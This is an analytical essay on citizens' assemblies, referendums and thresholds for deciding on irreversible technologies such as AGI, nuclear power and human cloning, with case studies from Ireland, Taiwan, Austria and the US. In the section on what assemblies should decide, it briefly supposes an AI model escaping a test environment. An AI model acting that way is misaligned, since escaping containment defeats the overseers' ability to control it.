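Ireland's parliament asked 99 citizens and a judge to review the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades. The members voted to replace the ban and permit much wider access to abortion. A parliamentary committee then studied their report, and in May 2018 about two thirds of voters chose to repeal the ban. Irish opinion had been moving that way for years, so the assembly may have changed the politicians' minds more than the voters'. It showed politicians that ordinary people would support a liberal law after spending five weekends on the subject.

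In British Columbia, Canada, 160 citizens spent most of 2004 studying how to elect the provincial parliament. They recommended a new system by 146 votes to 7. The government put it to a referendum, as promised, but had set a threshold of 60%. The proposal got 57.7%, so the old system stayed. Many voters had barely heard of the proposal and had not studied the issue as the members had.

The French convention had a much wider mandate. Its 150 members were asked to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice", and they produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit these unfiltered to voters or parliament, or to enact them directly, but he rejected three, and the government and parliament diluted many others. For example, the members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make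 the trip in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours.

It was easier to check whether Moon had kept his promise than whether Macron had, because Moon had one yes-or-no answer to carry out and anyone could see whether construction was under way. Macron had 149 proposals and could claim to have honoured most of them. Adopting only part of a long list is also partly reasonable, because a government has to fit the proposals into a budget and existing law. An authority that wants people to believe its promise should put a few definite choices to the assembly and say in advance what reasons would justify refusing the result.

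### People who were not in the room

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to letting assemblies make binding decisions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that members stop resembling the public as they learn about the issue and change their minds. Citizens who disagree with the assembly's decision have to obey people whom nobody elected and nobody can remove, which Lafont calls blind deference. Voters also defer to a political party, but they can pick one whose aims they share and vote it out later.

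A more representative sample would not answer the objection that assemblies leave other citizens with little control. At best, it shows what the public would think if it had studied the question. Landemore and other defenders of assemblies reply that elections also leave citizens with little control, and that elected politicians are less like the public and often less informed about the question at hand. This is a fair criticism of parliaments, but it leaves open what a citizen who dislikes an assembly's decision can do about it.

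Lafont thinks assemblies should inform and provoke public debate but leave the decision to the citizens. Ireland's procedure comes close to this, because voters had a year to argue about the assembly's conclusions before they decided. South Korea's is harder to defend, although Moon and his cabinet formally gave the order and voters could have punished his party for it. Lafont's argument does not depend on whether people outside an assembly trust it, which is an empirical question.

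The objection is more serious for AGI, because later voters might be unable to reverse the decision, and the assembly of a few hundred people that made it would have disbanded.

### A consultation by chatbot

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, has proposed a worldwide process for AI. Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for choosing citizens by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (2023). Landemore would still prefer years of in-person meetings around the world, but thinks there may no longer be time. She therefore sets out three tiers that run at different speeds in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026).

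The quickest tier is a consultation through the chatbots that people already use. OpenAI, Google and Meta each reach around a billion people a month. Users would tell the chatbots what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it, and the models would turn the answers into a draft "global constitution" within months. In the next tier, people would deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft. The slowest tier is a series of local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene the global assembly. The result would carry moral weight, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, but no court would enforce it.

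Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity. A billion users could still leave out most of the people who dislike AI or cannot get online, just as enlarging an assembly does not correct for the people who decline to take part. Landemore answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. This reply works for a statement of principles that people can keep revising, but it would not work for permission to take an irreversible step, because the excluded people might never get the chance to correct it.

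The models that summarise the answers could also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. It found that the models' responses often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and were sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society. Using several models together might expose some of their mistakes, but a few companies would still control them all.

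In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a related idea, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In simulations, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, if they spoke later, or if they ran on Anthropic's Claude. Unless the organisers control for these factors, people who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, will have more influence than others.

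The researchers then asked 746 people to try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent to it, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred joining the discussion to sending an agent, but they preferred sending an agent to using the single model. The agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part in person. This is encouraging for using agents in discussions that people would otherwise miss.

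An earlier stage of the research is less encouraging for a global constitution. When the agents wrote policy statements in ordinary prose, the simulated people accepted them so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers got lasting disagreement only after they switched to dividing a budget, where more money for one priority meant less for another. A chatbot consultation might likewise find that nearly everyone agrees AI should be safe and benefit humanity, which would settle very little. Asking people how many years they would wait for a cure in return for a given reduction in risk would be more informative.

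### Companies as hosts

Landemore wants the companies to begin because they have the infrastructure and no government is moving fast enough. The companies have run many experiments so far, but these have had few consequences.

Anthropic's 2023 exercise contributed one clause to the training of a deployed model. In one week in 2025, the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. Landemore counts this as proof that the chatbot consultation is feasible. But a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

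OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also in 2023, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to build prototypes for collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

Meta brought together the most people to deliberate. Its 2022 Community Forum, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, asked small online groups about harassment in virtual reality. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 6,342 participants in 2022 and 1,529 in 2023, across 32 countries. The 2023 forum and another in 2024 dealt with generative AI, including what chatbots should disclose to users and how long companies should keep data. In 2025 reporters obtained Meta's internal rules for its AI systems. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab that had helped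 run the forums, saw them as a reminder that a small group still makes such rules in private (Siu, in *Let the Public Govern AI*, 2025).

None of these exercises asked whether the company should build its next model. A company has little reason to ask a question whose answer could cost it billions of dollars, and if it chooses both the question and the experts, it will seldom get a result it wants to ignore. Companies could still supply the platform if a public body wrote the question, chose the witnesses and published the data. They would also have to hand over evidence. At Shin-Kori, an expert panel could check both sides' figures, but much of what an assembly would need to know about frontier AI is in unpublished test results.

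Moving the process into government reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing, and select three constitutions for AI models. They would choose from a pool supplied partly by the AI companies and would not write any themselves. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably vet the members' training materials. Selecting a constitution is much easier than drafting one, but members would need the power to reject every option.

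### A witness between rivals

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress in frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that the race will continue anyway because neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow down first. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

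Landemore and Tang base their argument on a game called the stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, which feeds everyone for days. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 10p, so it should slow down only if p is above 60%. Neither country has to be forced to slow down if each has good reason to believe the other will, so Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators whom the companies hire to apply the companies' own limits cannot reassure a rival government.

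The argument depends on those payoffs. If racing against a rival who has slowed down were worth 12, each country would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which assurance alone cannot solve. Landemore and Tang think the stag hunt is the better description, because a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the country that holds it. A government that considers AGI safe, or expects its lead to be permanent, will disagree, and an assembly would first have to persuade that government of the danger.

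It is also unclear how far citizens could serve as witnesses. People drawn by lot cannot tell from a visit to a data centre what is running on its chips. They could decide which limits inspectors should enforce and question the inspectors in public. The American and Chinese governments might find this harder to dismiss as each other's propaganda. A sample of 1,000 people proportional to world population would include about 40 Americans and 170 Chinese, so neither country could control the vote. But governments can pressure their own citizens, and members from authoritarian countries might need secret ballots and protection after they went home. Without these safeguards, rival countries would have good reason to doubt what the members said.

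A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI aims more modestly to add local assemblies and a global one to the UN's existing meetings on AI governance. This would let citizens present their views without requiring the US or Chinese government to let them decide anything important.

### Questions that suit an assembly

Altman recently said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Austin (2026) criticises this remark in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* because nobody elected Altman to make this trade. An assembly can decide at least as well as a chief executive how many bad things to accept, how bad they may be, and in return for what. These questions depend on values, and members can take months over them.

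*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue 2026) separates such questions from tasks for which assemblies are badly suited. If a model escapes from a test environment, engineers have to find out how within hours. Gathering a few hundred people and teaching them the background would take too long, and sharing some of the details might help others cause harm. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set the limits of emergency action beforehand. It could decide, for instance, when officials may shut down a data centre, and for how long without parliament's consent. Officials would then act at once within those limits, and a later assembly would review whether they had kept to them.

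This division of labour is sensible, but the decision whether to build AGI belongs partly to each side. An assembly could make its answer conditional, for example by permitting a training run only if independent evaluators put the chance of catastrophe below a stated figure. Members would also have to specify whose estimate counts when the evaluators disagree.

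## Referendums and approval thresholds

A referendum avoids Lafont's objection that citizens' assemblies make people obey strangers, because every eligible voter can take part. But somebody still has to choose the date, the wording and the share of votes needed for approval. In August 2025, about 74% of voters in a Taiwanese referendum wanted a nuclear plant to keep operating, but the proposal failed because the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of all eligible voters.

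### Who calls the vote and what it binds

In practice, a binding referendum may constrain a government little more than an advisory one like Sweden's. International IDEA's *Are referendum results binding?* lists Taiwan's results as always binding. But according to Focus Taiwan's *Opposition fast-tracks referendum proposals on nuclear policy, euthanasia* (2026), they bind the government for only two years, and a government can follow the ballot's wording while ignoring what most voters meant by it.

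Who can call the vote also matters. Politicians tend to call one when they expect to win or hope to embarrass their rivals, while a petition can force a vote on a question they would rather avoid. Under the Central Election Commission's *Referendum Act* (2018), about 2,000 Taiwanese citizens can propose a question, and it goes to a vote if 1.5% of the electorate, roughly 300,000 people, sign within six months. The legislature can also call a vote, as can the cabinet with the legislature's approval. The Act requires a petition to be "objectively neutral" and to deal with one issue, but exempts the legislature's questions from these rules. The exemption seems backwards, since a party that writes the question will usually campaign for one of the answers.

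### A finished reactor in Austria

Austria's parliament unanimously backed a nuclear power plant in the 1960s, and in 1972 construction began on a 700-megawatt reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. In 1976 the government started a campaign to teach the public about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The campaign set off a public argument, and by the next year large crowds were demonstrating against the plant. Parliament then passed a law that would let the reactor start, and put the law to a binding referendum on 5 November 1978.

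Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, hinted that he might resign if he lost the referendum. This gave conservatives who had no objection to the reactor a reason to vote against it.

The law lost by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, or 50.47% to 49.53%. The margin was 30,068 votes, so the reactor would have started if 15,035 people had switched sides. About 76,000 others cast blank or invalid ballots.

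In Austria's 1978 referendum on whether to start the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, Lower Austria, where the plant stands, voted narrowly in favour, as did Vienna. But in Vorarlberg, more than 400 kilometres away on the Swiss border, 84% voted no. Without Vorarlberg, the yes side would have won by more than 50,000 votes. If Austria had weighted votes by how much each person had to lose in an accident, as some versions of the all-affected principle would, the reactor might well have started.

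Kreisky stayed in office, and his party increased its majority at an election six months later. In December 1978 parliament banned nuclear power stations. Some politicians tried to lift the ban, but their efforts subsided after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In 1999 parliament made the ban part of constitutional law, which it can change only by a two-thirds vote. A referendum decided by less than one percentage point had led to a ban that a simple majority could no longer lift. By then, however, the ban had become far more popular, and parliament had unanimously reaffirmed the country's anti-nuclear policy in 1997.

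### Taiwan votes four times

In November 2018 Taiwanese voters voted to repeal a clause in the Electricity Act that required every nuclear plant to stop by 2025. The vote was 5,895,560 to 4,014,215, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes to End Nuclear-Free* (2026). The government, led by the anti-nuclear Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), deleted the clause. Two months later its economy minister announced that no plant would get an extension, partly because of "strong public objection". This was legal because the referendum removed the deadline but didn't require any reactor to stay open. The remaining reactors closed as their 40-year licences expired.

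The second vote, in December 2021, asked whether to start up the mothballed Fourth Nuclear Power Plant. Under an amendment that took effect in 2018, a proposal passes only if yes votes outnumber no votes and come from at least a quarter of all eligible voters. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that this threshold was 4,956,367 votes and that all four questions on the ballot that day failed.

Taiwan's last working reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut down in May 2025. Days later the opposition parties, which control the legislature, called a third referendum, on whether Maanshan should continue to operate once the authorities had confirmed that it was safe. On 23 August, 4,341,432 people voted yes and 1,511,693 voted no, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*. But turnout was below 30%. The proposal needed 5,000,523 yes votes, according to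 Nuclear Engineering International, and fell short by 659,091.

President Lai Ching-te, who also belongs to the DPP, told the public to accept the result, but he did not treat it as an order to abandon nuclear power. He said a single referendum could not provide the scientific verification that safety required. A law passed that May already let operators apply to run reactors for another 20 years. The state power company applied in March 2026, and World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that the nuclear regulator finished reviewing the plan in September. More safety inspections remain, but the economy minister has said Maanshan could restart as soon as 2028. Supporters of the restart therefore got much of what they wanted despite losing the referendum. As Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) explains,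 Lai's government had been considering restarts as part of a broader change in the party's policy.

In the fourth vote, on 28 November 2026, people voted on whether the government should abolish its "nuclear-free homeland" policy by using nuclear power to "revitalise the economy". The wording was leading, and it left no good answer for voters who wanted to end the policy but doubted that this would help the economy. The proposal passed by 7,434,677 votes to 4,557,768, or 62% to 38%, according to the preliminary count in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The yes votes came from 37% of the electorate, well above the required quarter.

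The referendum result does not restart any reactor or automatically repeal the laws that make a nuclear-free Taiwan an official goal. ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy and reopen door to nuclear* (2026) reports that the cabinet promised to respect the result but set three conditions for using nuclear power: safety, a solution for the waste, and "social consensus". The cabinet should explain what would count as a social consensus if 62% of voters do not.

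The date of each vote probably mattered as much as public opinion. The 2018 and 2026 proposals were held on the same day as nationwide local elections and passed, while the 2021 and 2025 proposals were not held on the day of a nationwide election and failed. The parties know that timing matters. In 2017 the DPP passed a law that put referendums on election days, but the party separated them again in 2019, arguing that holding ten referendums alongside the 2018 elections had caused long queues and that counting had begun before everyone had voted. According to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature approves return of referendums on national election days* (2025), the opposition reunited them in November 2025. Voters had rejected the same change in 2021, in a referendum not held on an election day.

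### A large majority in Kazakhstan

On 6 October 2024 Kazakhstan voted on whether to build a nuclear power plant. According to the official count, 5,561,937 people voted yes and 2,045,271 voted no, or 73% in favour. Turnout was 64%. The result was striking because the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan for decades and many people there remain afraid of radiation.

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev decided whether and when to hold the vote. In June 2023 a deputy energy minister ruled out a referendum, and in September Tokayev announced one. The government held 20 public hearings in August 2024, but Radio Free Europe reported that organisers turned off opponents' microphones and kept some critics out. Police detained an activist before the hearing in Semey, near the old test site. Later that month the energy minister complained that a group he did not name was campaigning against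 the plant, and said his ministry had contacted law enforcement.

The ballot left out the question of whether Russia would build the plant, which many critics cared about. The government postponed choosing a builder until after the vote and picked Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, in June 2025.

In a poll that August by a government-affiliated institute, 53.1% supported the plant and 32.5% opposed it. Among those with an opinion, 62% were in favour, 11 points below the official result. Undecided people may have decided in favour of the plant, opponents may have stayed at home, or officials may have falsified the count. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because there was no free opposition to watch the counting and publish its own figures. Even an honest count would only weakly authorize the plant if opponents could not safely make their case.

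### The same votes under four rules

The table applies four common rules to these results. A simple majority requires more yes votes than no votes. A 50% turnout quorum also requires half of all eligible voters to take part, and a 25% approval quorum also requires a quarter of them to vote yes. A 60% supermajority requires three fifths of the valid votes.

| Proposal | Yes, of valid votes | Turnout | Yes, of electorate | Simple majority | 50% turnout quorum | 25% approval quorum | 60% supermajority |
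|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978, start the reactor | 49.5% | 64.1% | 31.0% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Austria 1978, had the question been whether to forbid it | 50.5% | 64.1% | 31.6% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Taiwan 2025, keep Maanshan operating | 74.2% | 29.5% | 21.7% | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Kazakhstan 2024, build a plant | 73.1% | 63.7% | 45.3% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

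The rule decided the outcome in Taiwan, where the proposal passes easily under a simple majority or a supermajority but fails under either quorum. In Austria, the rule would have mattered only if the question had been reversed. If Austrians had voted on whether to ban the reactor, and a ban had needed 60%, the same opinions would have let the reactor start. Kazakhstan's proposal passes under every rule, although its vote was the least free of the three, because thresholds do not protect against a government that silences the other side.

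The table's results hold only if people would have voted the same way under every rule, which is unlikely. In November 2026, 4,557,768 Taiwanese voted no, slightly more than had voted yes in August 2025. The two questions were different, and some people may have changed their minds between the votes. But Taiwan probably had enough opponents of nuclear power to make the 2025 vote close, and many more of them would have had a reason to vote under a simple majority rule. The 74% yes vote was therefore a poor measure of public opinion, and rejecting the proposal was less unfair than it looks.

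### Winning by staying home

A 50% turnout quorum can let the smaller side defeat a proposal by not voting. Suppose 45% of the electorate supports a proposal, 30% opposes it and the remaining 25% never votes. If both sides vote, turnout is 75% and the proposal passes by 45 to 30. If the opponents stay home, turnout is only 45% and the proposal fails.

When opponents boycott the vote, a 50% turnout quorum in effect requires half of the whole electorate to vote yes. None of the yes votes described above, including Kazakhstan's, reached that level. Taiwan explicitly requires it for constitutional amendments. The first amendment put to voters there, a 2022 proposal to lower the voting age to 18, failed, according to the Central Election Commission's *National Referendum*.

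A turnout requirement also invalidated Lithuania's 2008 referendum on keeping its Ignalina nuclear plant open for longer than it had promised the European Union. More than 91% voted yes, but turnout was 48.4%, and half the electorate had to vote for the result to be valid. About 42,000 more voters would have been enough for the yes side to win, even if all of them had voted no.

A boycott also weakens the secret ballot. If opponents stay home, an employer or a neighbour can guess how anybody seen at a polling station will vote. People who are afraid of being identified may then stay home too, which helps the boycott.

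An approval quorum mostly solves these problems, because a no vote can never help a proposal pass. Opponents may still prefer a quiet campaign, since publicity also brings out supporters. Taiwan used to have a 50% turnout quorum instead, and all six proposals put to voters from 2004 to 2008 failed. In 2004 the main opposition party, the Kuomintang, encouraged its supporters to vote for president but refuse the referendum ballots. Lawmakers lowered the thresholds in December 2017 (Taipei Times 2017).

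Without a quorum, a twentieth of the public could authorize a dangerous technology if few others voted. But under a quorum, not voting has the same effect whether a person opposes the proposal or is content to let others decide. A quorum is also easier to reach when the referendum is held on the same day as an election, so a government that sets one should fix the timing too, before it knows which side the timing will help.

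### When the losers cannot try again

In the early 1980s, when West Germans were protesting against nuclear power and new missiles, Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe argued that a majority's right to decide depends on conditions that decisions on these issues may not meet. They made this case in *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"), a collection they edited in 1984.

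One of those conditions is that the minority can later become the majority and reverse the decision. This gives the losers a reason to obey, because they can still persuade others and win next time. It also restrains the winners, who know they may lose. An irreversible decision removes both incentives. If a majority builds reactors, a later majority can close them but cannot get rid of the radioactive waste, which will outlast everyone who voted. Guggenberger and Offe also worried that a large group with little at stake could outvote a smaller group with a great deal at stake.

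Nuclear policy has been easier to reverse than this argument implies. The Taiwanese who lost in 2021 and 2025 won in 2026, and Sweden went from planning to close its reactors to planning new ones. The argument applies better to AGI, if Lazar and Pascal are right that people might give it so much authority that they could no longer take it back. A minority that was right about the danger could not then use a later election to reverse the decision.

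One objection is that forgoing AGI would also have permanent costs. Guggenberger and Offe's argument can still hold if it concerns people's power to choose, as Goodin's argument about future generations does, because the next electorate can lift a ban.

Guggenberger and Offe weaken the case for letting a simple majority make an irreversible decision, but they do not show that a minority has a better claim. If 55% of voters want to build and the law does not let them, the other 45% decide for everyone. Simple majority rule also has advantages that do not depend on whether a decision can be reversed. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that always gives a result (counting a tie as one), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. People who cannot reverse a decision still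 have an interest in counting equally when it is made.

### A higher bar for building

Requiring a supermajority to build is the obvious compromise. It treats all voters alike but makes building harder to approve than forgoing, and that difference needs to be justified.

The size of the possible disaster is a weaker reason to raise the approval threshold than it seems. In the earlier example, success was worth +100 and disaster −800, so building was worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeded 8/9, or about 89%. A voter who accepts those values and puts the chance at 80% will already vote no. If 55% vote yes, 55% think the chance is high enough despite the danger. Raising the threshold because a disaster would be so bad counts the danger twice, unless voters are ignoring it or the disaster would also harm people who cannot vote.

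One reason to require a supermajority for building is that a society can vote again after deciding not to build, but not after deciding to build, so supporters have to win only once. Suppose that support for building averages 48% and varies randomly from vote to vote, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. It will exceed 50% in about one vote in four. If there are five votes and the swings are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 77%, even though most people are usually against building. With a 60% threshold, that chance is almost zero.

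But the higher threshold can also block a lasting majority. If average support is 57%, a 60% threshold would block building in about five votes out of six. Taiwan's 2018 proposal, with 59.5%, would have failed by half a point. A minority can be as mistaken or self-interested as a majority, and under this rule just over 40% of voters can block building indefinitely.

Requiring two simple majorities a few years apart might be better. In the same example, a proposal with 48% average support would win both votes only 6% of the time, while one with 57% would win both 98% of the time. Sweden changes its constitution in a similar way, through two votes in parliament with an election in between. A second vote helps less if voters are still making the same mistake, for example because the companies have hidden evidence of a danger. The procedure also delays the decision by years, which may be too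 long if another country is about to build the technology.

Any special threshold should apply to the irreversible act, not to whichever side proposes a change. AI development is legal by default, so a referendum on AGI might well ask whether to ban it. If every referendum proposal needed 60%, 41% of voters could let companies go ahead with something the other 59% wanted to stop. The second row of the table has the same problem. The argument for a higher bar on building also fails if the ban itself is hard to reverse. Supporters of Austria's nuclear ban, for example, could not argue that a simple majority can always reconsider it, because lifting it now requires a two-thirds vote.

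### What voters are answering

Even a perfect threshold is of little use if people vote on something other than the question on the ballot. Kreisky's hint about resigning may have decided Austria's referendum. If slightly less than 1% of the no voters supported the reactor but voted against it to be rid of him, they changed the result. But some of his supporters may have voted yes out of loyalty, and nobody knows which group was larger.

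Taiwan's 2026 vote raises a similar doubt. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, told the Associated Press that he had barely seen the issue mentioned during the campaign. He thought the Kuomintang had used it to bring its supporters out for the local elections. Holding a referendum on an election day brings in millions of people who would otherwise stay home, but many of them will follow their party on a question they have hardly considered. A party's advice can be a sensible guide for a busy person, though it is less sensible if the party chose the question to win a different election.

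Campaign money can mislead voters too. Taiwan's Referendum Act forbids foreign donations and pays for at least five televised debates or presentations. It also requires campaign offices to report their income and spending, but only within 30 days after the vote, too late for voters to learn who paid for the advertisements. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999), a study of ballot measures in American states, found that business groups had trouble buying new laws but were much better at blocking those proposed by others. If this holds for AI, companies would have more influence over a referendum to ban AGI, where they need only create doubt, than over one to permit it, which is another reason to require the builders to seek permission.

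The timing of accidents is partly luck. Austria voted less than five months before the accident at Three Mile Island. If the accident had happened first, the result would probably have been much less close. Italians voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima. Voters are right to consider an accident, because it is evidence about the danger, but in the first weeks they know a lot about the victims and very little about the causes. Under the Central Election Commission's *Referendum Act* (2025), a vote takes place three to six months after the commission announces that a proposal has qualified. That may be enough time for the shock to fade, although an investigation often takes longer.

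AGI could present voters with the opposite problem. Several years without a disaster would reassure them, but would be little evidence that a system much more capable than its predecessors was safe. Most people cannot judge this themselves, so they would have to decide which experts to trust. Oregon has tried to help with this kind of problem by asking small panels of residents, chosen to resemble the electorate, to question both sides of a ballot measure and write a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet. The panels do not decide the result, so voters who distrust them can ignore their findings.

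## How human cloning was banned

In most countries, legislatures, courts and diplomats dealt with human cloning without asking the voters, usually after a commission had reported. As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever cloned a person, so Lazar and Pascal cite cloning as proof that people can hold a technology back. But the procedures worked badly. The United States still has no federal ban, a judge found a gap in Britain's, and the United Nations failed to produce a treaty even though almost every government wanted to forbid the birth of a cloned child.

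### One technique, two uses

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from another sheep's egg and replaced it with the nucleus of the adult cell. An electric pulse started the egg dividing, and the scientists later placed the embryo in a surrogate mother. Biologists call this method somatic cell nuclear transfer.

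With human cells, the same first steps could serve two purposes. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus to try to produce a baby. In research cloning, which supporters often call therapeutic cloning, scientists take the embryo apart after about five days to extract stem cells, which can become any type of cell in the body. These would match the donor's genes, so doctors hoped to use them to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept.

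Almost everyone opposed reproductive cloning, but research cloning divided people much as abortion did. People who believe that an embryo is already a person think research cloning creates people in order to kill them. To them, a law against reproductive cloning alone may be worse than no law, because it lets scientists make cloned embryos but forbids anyone to bring them to birth. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* quotes the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender's objection that such laws would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". Others regard an early embryo as a cluster of cells, and they think a ban on both kinds of cloning would harm patients without protecting anyone.

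### Agreement without a law in Washington

Within days of the announcement, President Bill Clinton banned federal funding for attempts to clone a person. He also gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a recently appointed panel, 90 days to report on the legal and ethical issues.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission agreed that trying to create a child by cloning was unacceptable "at this time" because the method was not safe. Its members did not agree on whether cloning would still be wrong if it became safe, and they found religious thinkers divided too. In *Recommendations of the Commission*, it therefore proposed a federal ban that would expire after three to five years. Before then, an oversight body would report on the science and on public understanding of the ethical issues, and Congress would decide whether to renew the ban. In the meantime, the commission asked private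 clinics to refrain voluntarily from attempting cloning and professional societies to declare any attempt unethical.

*Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (Clinton, 1997), sent on 9 June, asked for prompt enactment of a bill along these lines, with a five-year limit. The campaign group RAFI, now the ETC Group, replied that "a five year ban is no ban at all", expecting the ban to lapse just as companies became ready to sell cloning. It was wrong about the companies, but it had a point about the expiry date, because cloning would become legal again unless Congress renewed the ban. Renewal would have come due in about 2002, when Congress was deadlocked over research cloning, so the ban might have lapsed even though hardly anyone in Congress supported cloning a child.

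Congress never voted on Clinton's bill. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban cloning for both reproduction and research, but the Senate did not take up its version. The House passed the ban again in 2003, with the same result. In 2007 supporters of research cloning brought a bill to the House floor that banned only reproductive cloning. It lost 204 to 213, and neither side got its bill through Congress.

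President George W. Bush's advisers tried to find a compromise. In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously opposed reproductive cloning. Ten members wanted a four-year moratorium on research cloning, and seven wanted to allow it under regulation. CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban* reports that the eighteenth member had missed most of the meetings and took no position. The council did not recommend the permanent ban on research cloning that Bush favoured, although some of the ten believed such research could never be ethical and accepted a moratorium as a chance to keep making their case.

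The ten argued that a moratorium would stop either side from clinging to the status quo. This is only half right, because the moratorium would itself have become the status quo, which would have suited opponents of the research. Their better argument was that scientists might meanwhile find a way to get the same cells without embryos. Researchers did so in 2006 and 2007 by reprogramming ordinary adult cells, and much of the demand for research cloning disappeared. The seven had warned that delay could deprive patients of treatments. Waiting would probably have done little harm, though nobody could have known that in 2002, and the discovery drew on earlier work with embryonic stem cells.

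The United States ended up with partial rules. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration asserted that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse. The New Atlantis counts seven states that banned both uses of cloning and ten that banned only reproductive cloning, while more than half had no law on the subject.

### Fourteen days

Britain started earlier, because of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body. The first baby conceived this way was born in Britain in 1978. IVF left spare embryos, and people disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on them. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of parliamentary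 debates.

The committee consulted about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) describes how the committee looked for a rule that people could accept whether or not they considered an embryo a person, because it could not resolve that disagreement. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, suggested allowing research only until the 14th day after fertilisation. Around then, the embryo loses the ability to split into twins and develops the primitive streak, the first trace of the brain and spinal cord.

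Three committee members refused to endorse any research on embryos. Critics on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary, since a 13-day-old embryo differs little from a 15-day-old one, and complained that the committee had avoided the real question. Both criticisms are accurate, but they do little damage to a rule meant to let people who disagreed live under the same law. Inspectors can check whether a laboratory has kept an embryo longer than 14 days, but not whether it respects human life. A more serious defect was that the committee never published the evidence it had received or explained how that evidence affected its conclusions.

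The committee also proposed an independent licensing body with many lay members. Parliament created one, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, in 1990, six years after the report. The 14-day limit became law in more than a dozen countries. It was easy for scientists to accept at first because they could keep embryos alive outside the body for only about a week. After two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days in 2016, researchers began to ask for a longer limit.

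### Nineteen days

The drafters of the 1990 Act had tried to prevent cloning, but their ban covered the method scientists knew at the time. As Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains, the Act forbade licences for replacing the nucleus of a cell "of an embryo". Dolly's makers had replaced the nucleus of an egg. The government thought this did not matter, because the authority could refuse a licence for any work on human embryos. But the Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation.

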